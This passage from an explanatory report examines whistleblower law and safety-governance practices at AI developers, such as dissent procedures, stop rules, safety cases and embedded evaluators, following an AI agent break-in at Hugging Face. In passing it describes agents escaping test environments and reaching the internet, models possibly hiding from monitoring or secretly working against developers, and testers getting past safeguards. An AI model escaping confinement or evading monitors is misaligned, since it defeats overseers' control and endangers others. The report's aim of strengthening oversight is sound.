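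The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, and could report it inside or outside the company. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes over these protections into private arbitration.

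Sayidali and colleagues favour this standard because it requires neither a broken law nor a catastrophe. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. Koch, a co-author, founded AIWI, so they are advocates for stronger protection, but their reading of the law seems sound. SB 53 would have helped only if the employee had expected catastrophic harm or a breach of the Act.

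In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A separate draft from two House members also includes whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. If the override covered SB 53, employees could gain a federal right but lose the quarterly reports to directors that California requires.

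New York's RAISE Act imposes safety and incident-reporting duties on large AI developers. The state's general labour law matters more to a worried employee, because it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception, since most states protect only reports of legal violations.

### A tester with a doubt

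Suppose a tester gets past a new model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks in 1 out of 20 attempts. She thinks this is too often, but neither the law nor her company's safety framework sets a limit. Her manager has listened to her concern and still wants to release the model. The table shows whether she would be protected if she raised it beyond her manager.

| Rule | Would it protect her? |
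|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes on paper, since inadequate safeguards count as a safety concern |
| Anthropic's published policy | Not clearly, because she does not suspect a breach of the scaling policy |
| Google's internal policy | Yes, according to its survey answers |
| Meta's planned procedure | Only if she fears a catastrophe |
| xAI's internal policy | Probably not, because xAI named only violations of the law |
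| SB 53 | Only if she reasonably believes that the release creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophic harm |
| EU Directive | Yes, if EU law covers her job and she reasonably believes the safeguards fall short of the AI Act |
| New York labour law | Probably, if she works there and the danger to public safety is substantial and specific |
| Federal bill | Probably, if Congress passes it and the danger is substantial and specific |

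In Europe, she could be protected even if a court later decided that the safeguards were lawful, because she had good reason to think otherwise. However, a 5% failure rate alone may not show a specific danger. Her case would be stronger if she could describe an attack that the model made possible, who could carry it out and how much damage it would do.

Her legal protection also depends on where she works, since the law could protect her for reporting a doubt in New York but not for reporting the same doubt in California. Protection from retaliation would not delay the release, because none of these laws requires the company to wait while someone considers her report.

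## Which practices carry over to AI developers

The tester in the last example might keep her job, but the developer might still release the model without answering her question. NASA's formal dissent procedure would entitle her to a recorded decision from a manager above her own. Several writers think AI developers should adopt such practices, and OpenAI has begun to adopt some.

### Arguing from three disasters

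Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms behind the loss of Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers. Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and does no visible harm after release, because people then assume that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's divisions keep information from the people who need it. Finally, independent oversight erodes because developers write, apply and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

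The proposed remedy is to record every safety objection, answer it in writing and send it up a line of management that is not under pressure to release. Safety staff in that line could delay or stop a release, and the managers who wanted the release could not overrule them.

Events at OpenAI fit part of this diagnosis. The leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board, which other staff had seen weeks earlier. But all three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

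Suppose that 1 in 100 hazardous projects ends in disaster, and that every disaster involves heavy production pressure. If 80% of successful projects have the same pressure, finding it at an AI developer raises the estimated chance of disaster only from 1% to about 1.2%. If just 10% of them have it, the estimate rises to about 9%. Studying three disasters can't show whether the share of successful projects under such pressure is closer to 80% or 10%. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. They treat this as support for their argument, but such a widespread condition is a poor guide to which organisation is in trouble.

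Their remedy, a duty to answer objections in writing, also fits Three Mile Island badly, because it only works if someone objects. They write that in all three cases managers overruled people who had raised concerns through the proper channels. But by their own account, operators at Three Mile Island had got used to working around small faults without reporting them, and the information never reached anyone who could act on it.

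A remedy needs support from cases that went well. NASA's 2009 postponement of Discovery's launch over concerns about a valve is one such case, although nobody knows whether the valve would have failed. The people who wanted to launch had to produce evidence that it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and suggest a way to tell learning from drift. A developer that is learning would change its safety policies when it discovers something about a hazard, while one that is drifting would loosen them when competitors advance. OpenAI shows signs of both. AI News quotes a 2025 clause under which the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules, which significantly set back its own research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major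 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Culture and rules

Kroll and colleagues are wary of copying any practice on its own. They write that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system, when it grows out of an organisation's history and who holds power there. They also write that documents help if people use them to work out what to do, but otherwise become a ritual that uses up resources. An appointed critic achieves little without independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

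They also argue that an organisation must do more than permit people to raise concerns. It has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, or people will argue the matter afresh each time. Their example comes from the software industry, where engineers who keep large internet services running agree an "error budget" with their managers. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for instance, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer than that, the company delays new features. Executives can often override the limit, but they have to hold a formal review of what happened.

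This is good evidence that a fast-moving software company can commit itself in advance. But an outage hurts the company itself by driving away customers, while much of the harm from an AI model may fall on others, so a developer has less reason to respect a safety limit than a limit on downtime. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety goes against a company's interests, the commitment has to be imposed from outside, for example by regulation.

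Their warning applies to trust more than to authority. The NRC could not order the staff at Millstone to trust their managers, but it could keep the reactors shut down until the company had a plan for handling employees' concerns. Similarly, an AI developer can decide within a week who may stop a test, but junior researchers may take years to believe it is safe for them to stop one.

### Six practices

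The table sets out what each of the older practices depends on and how far AI developers have adopted it.

| Practice | What it needs | Do AI developers have it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent with a written answer | A definite decision to object to, a named person who must reply, and a right of appeal | Partly. OpenAI's staff can take a concern to Compliance, but its policy promises neither written reasons nor an appeal | Managers answer in writing before the training run, test or release goes ahead |
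| Independent technical authority | Agreed requirements, and pay and appraisals outside the control of the product's managers | OpenAI has a safety group, but it only makes recommendations | Nobody can waive certain requirements without the group's consent |
| Power to stop | A clear limit, someone on duty who can act, and no penalty for a false alarm | OpenAI has had a rule for its more capable models since August 2026 | Other developers publish similar rules, and all of them publish how often staff stop work |
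| Confidential reporting | A recipient who cannot punish the reporter, and enough possible authors to hide among | OpenAI and Anthropic offer anonymous channels, each for its own staff | An outside body collects reports from all developers |
| Protection from retaliation | Penalties large and likely enough to deter managers | Several companies promise it, but the law has gaps | The law covers dangers that break no rule, and outsiders review disputed dismissals |
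| Early declaration of a near miss | A trigger that leaves managers no discretion, and independent investigators | OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, but not after the signs of trouble in May and June | A developer declares a near miss whenever an agent crosses the boundary of a test |

The power to stop an activity has carried over best. Under the rule that Help Net Security describes, serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is now to pause, whereas in June the staff on call let a test continue after an alert. Pausing can make economic sense even when most alerts are false. If a pause costs $50,000 and an escape would cost $50 million (both figures invented), then by the earlier threshold of C/L, pausing is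 worthwhile if at least one alert in 1,000 is real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers.

Technical authority is much weaker at AI developers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders to recommend safeguards. Senior leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A NASA technical authority, by contrast, can refuse to waive certain requirements.

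Confidential reporting would need more redesign than Barkett and colleagues suggest. They want an "anonymous" system modelled on NASA's, but NASA's is confidential, meaning that its staff see the reporter's name and then remove it. Removing the name gives little protection when only a dozen people know about a test. A scheme covering several developers could also remove the company's name, so that a report of an agent reaching the internet through a software library might have come from any of them. Neither the employers nor a regulator that fines them should run the scheme. The FAA handed its own system to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could penalise them.

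Disputed dismissals show how hard it is to protect people who speak up. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but the researchers called this a pretext. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

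Whoever is right, the episode may discourage others from raising concerns. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An AI developer could voluntarily let an outside reviewer settle such disputes under the standard of proof that US nuclear law sets for employers.

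### Where AI development differs

NASA's engineers could point to a written requirement that the shuttle's tank must not shed debris. AI developers have few requirements that outsiders have agreed to, so their staff have a harder time showing that a model violates one. The companies also keep changing their own requirements. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

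Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature standards could take decades to arrive. He prefers rough commitments that companies adopt early and revise often, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. This advice is sensible for deciding what a limit should be but less useful for deciding who enforces it, because an objector cannot rely on a requirement that her managers can rewrite during the argument.

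Many concerns about AI are also hard to quantify. Thiokol's engineers had the same difficulty with their concern about the cold before Challenger's launch, but they could measure how far a joint opened. Nobody has an equally direct measure of whether a model is deceptive. In their dissent procedures, AI developers should therefore ask for a clear reason, as NASA does, rather than a probability.

Withdrawing a faulty model can greatly reduce the harm it does. Suppose a faulty model does $1 million of harm a day, and delaying to check it would cost $1 million. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after four days, the harm is $4 million, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 25%. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep running a copy. After 1,000 days the harm is $1 billion, and the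 delay would have been worthwhile at any chance above 0.1%. An agent that escapes onto other people's computers may be just as hard to recall. Developers can therefore reasonably accept a weaker case for updating a hosted chatbot than for publishing weights or testing an agent that can hack.

A developer may also argue that delay is pointless if its rivals will not wait. If a competitor's model would cause half of the harm anyway, the benefit of holding back is halved. If every company reasons this way, none of them will wait. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic, which then had the lead, to hold back its own next top models in return. The argument about rivals is weak for hazards during testing, because a break-in by one company's agents does the same damage however fast its competitors are moving.

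Staff at AI developers may have large shareholdings to lose, but they can change employer easily. Kroll and colleagues point out that leading experts leave companies they think are careless about safety, which gives employers a reason to listen. Resigning can also attract more attention than an internal memo. KJZZ reports that lawmakers took notice when an Anthropic researcher resigned with dire warnings after the Hugging Face break-in. However, each departure leaves the company with one fewer person likely to object next time.

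### When the test is the hazard

A review just before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged more generally that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

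OpenAI's earlier rules had covered this only in part. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required the company to reduce the risks of models with "High" capabilities before release, but it required safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied to released models and only in some cases to models the company used internally.

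Tests can be dangerous in older industries too. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a planned safety test. As Kroll and colleagues recount, the plant had put the test off for many hours to keep supplying power to factories trying to meet production quotas. The delay created a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

A dangerous AI test needs something like a flight readiness review, at which staff ask what the model could do if the test environment failed. Reviewing every small test this way would be slow and might turn into the kind of ritual that Kroll and colleagues describe. A developer could reserve the full review for tests that switch off safeguards or measure a model's ability to hack, which would have included the tests of July 2026.

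### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposal to apply safety cases to training, in which its teams would argue that a model is safe before training continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

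In a simplified, invented safety case, a developer might claim that a training run cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support this with two further claims, that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitoring will catch it in time if it does. Each claim needs evidence. OpenAI collects some evidence of this kind by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from their test environments.

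When a developer makes specific safety claims, critics can challenge one of them instead of a general assurance. Suppose a developer relies on one safeguard to confine a model and another to detect escapes, and each fails one time in 10. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 100. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding from the monitoring. If the monitoring misses half of the models that escape, both safeguards will fail one time in 20, which is five times as often. A tester who doubts that the failures are unrelated could object without knowing how to make the model escape.

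In August, before it published the September proposal, OpenAI kept many tests and training tasks involving its Astra models paused until their environments met a separate, new security standard. Thezvi was not sure the proposal would be enough, but thought a full version of it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

However, the people who write a safety case usually want the work to go ahead. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. A developer could make a weak safety case look stronger in the same way, unless someone independent has to approve changes to its assumptions.

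OpenAI has not gone that far. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and that the board's committee may oversee those decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review is only nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Time may be the scarcest of these, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor.

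### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside the company and the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
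- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, and may return for about eight weeks in 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much independence an evaluator can get. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the point, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

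Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR had proposed a broader study that would include internal incidents. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so a complaint like the two employees' e-mails about monitoring would fall outside their work. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI says it worked out the terms with the evaluators' input to balance access against security and confidentiality, which are serious concerns when outsiders can see unreleased models. The agreements cover only OpenAI, so they don't show how Anthropic is carrying out its pledge.

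Depending on AI companies for income could further weaken the evaluators' independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares small evaluators in this position with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. CNBC found that basic questions about evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines were still open in October.

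Even a fully independent evaluator can miss a hazard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's settings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes evaluators as the weaker party in dealings with developers. But outsiders do find problems that a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

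The November agreements provide for assessments and reports but not a veto. Dario Amodei had gone further in June, calling for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his example was the FAA. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the company also wanted mandatory national safety requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. An agency with a veto would give objectors someone outside the company who could act on their concerns. It would also need its own experts. The FAA could have withheld approval from the 737 MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing employees.
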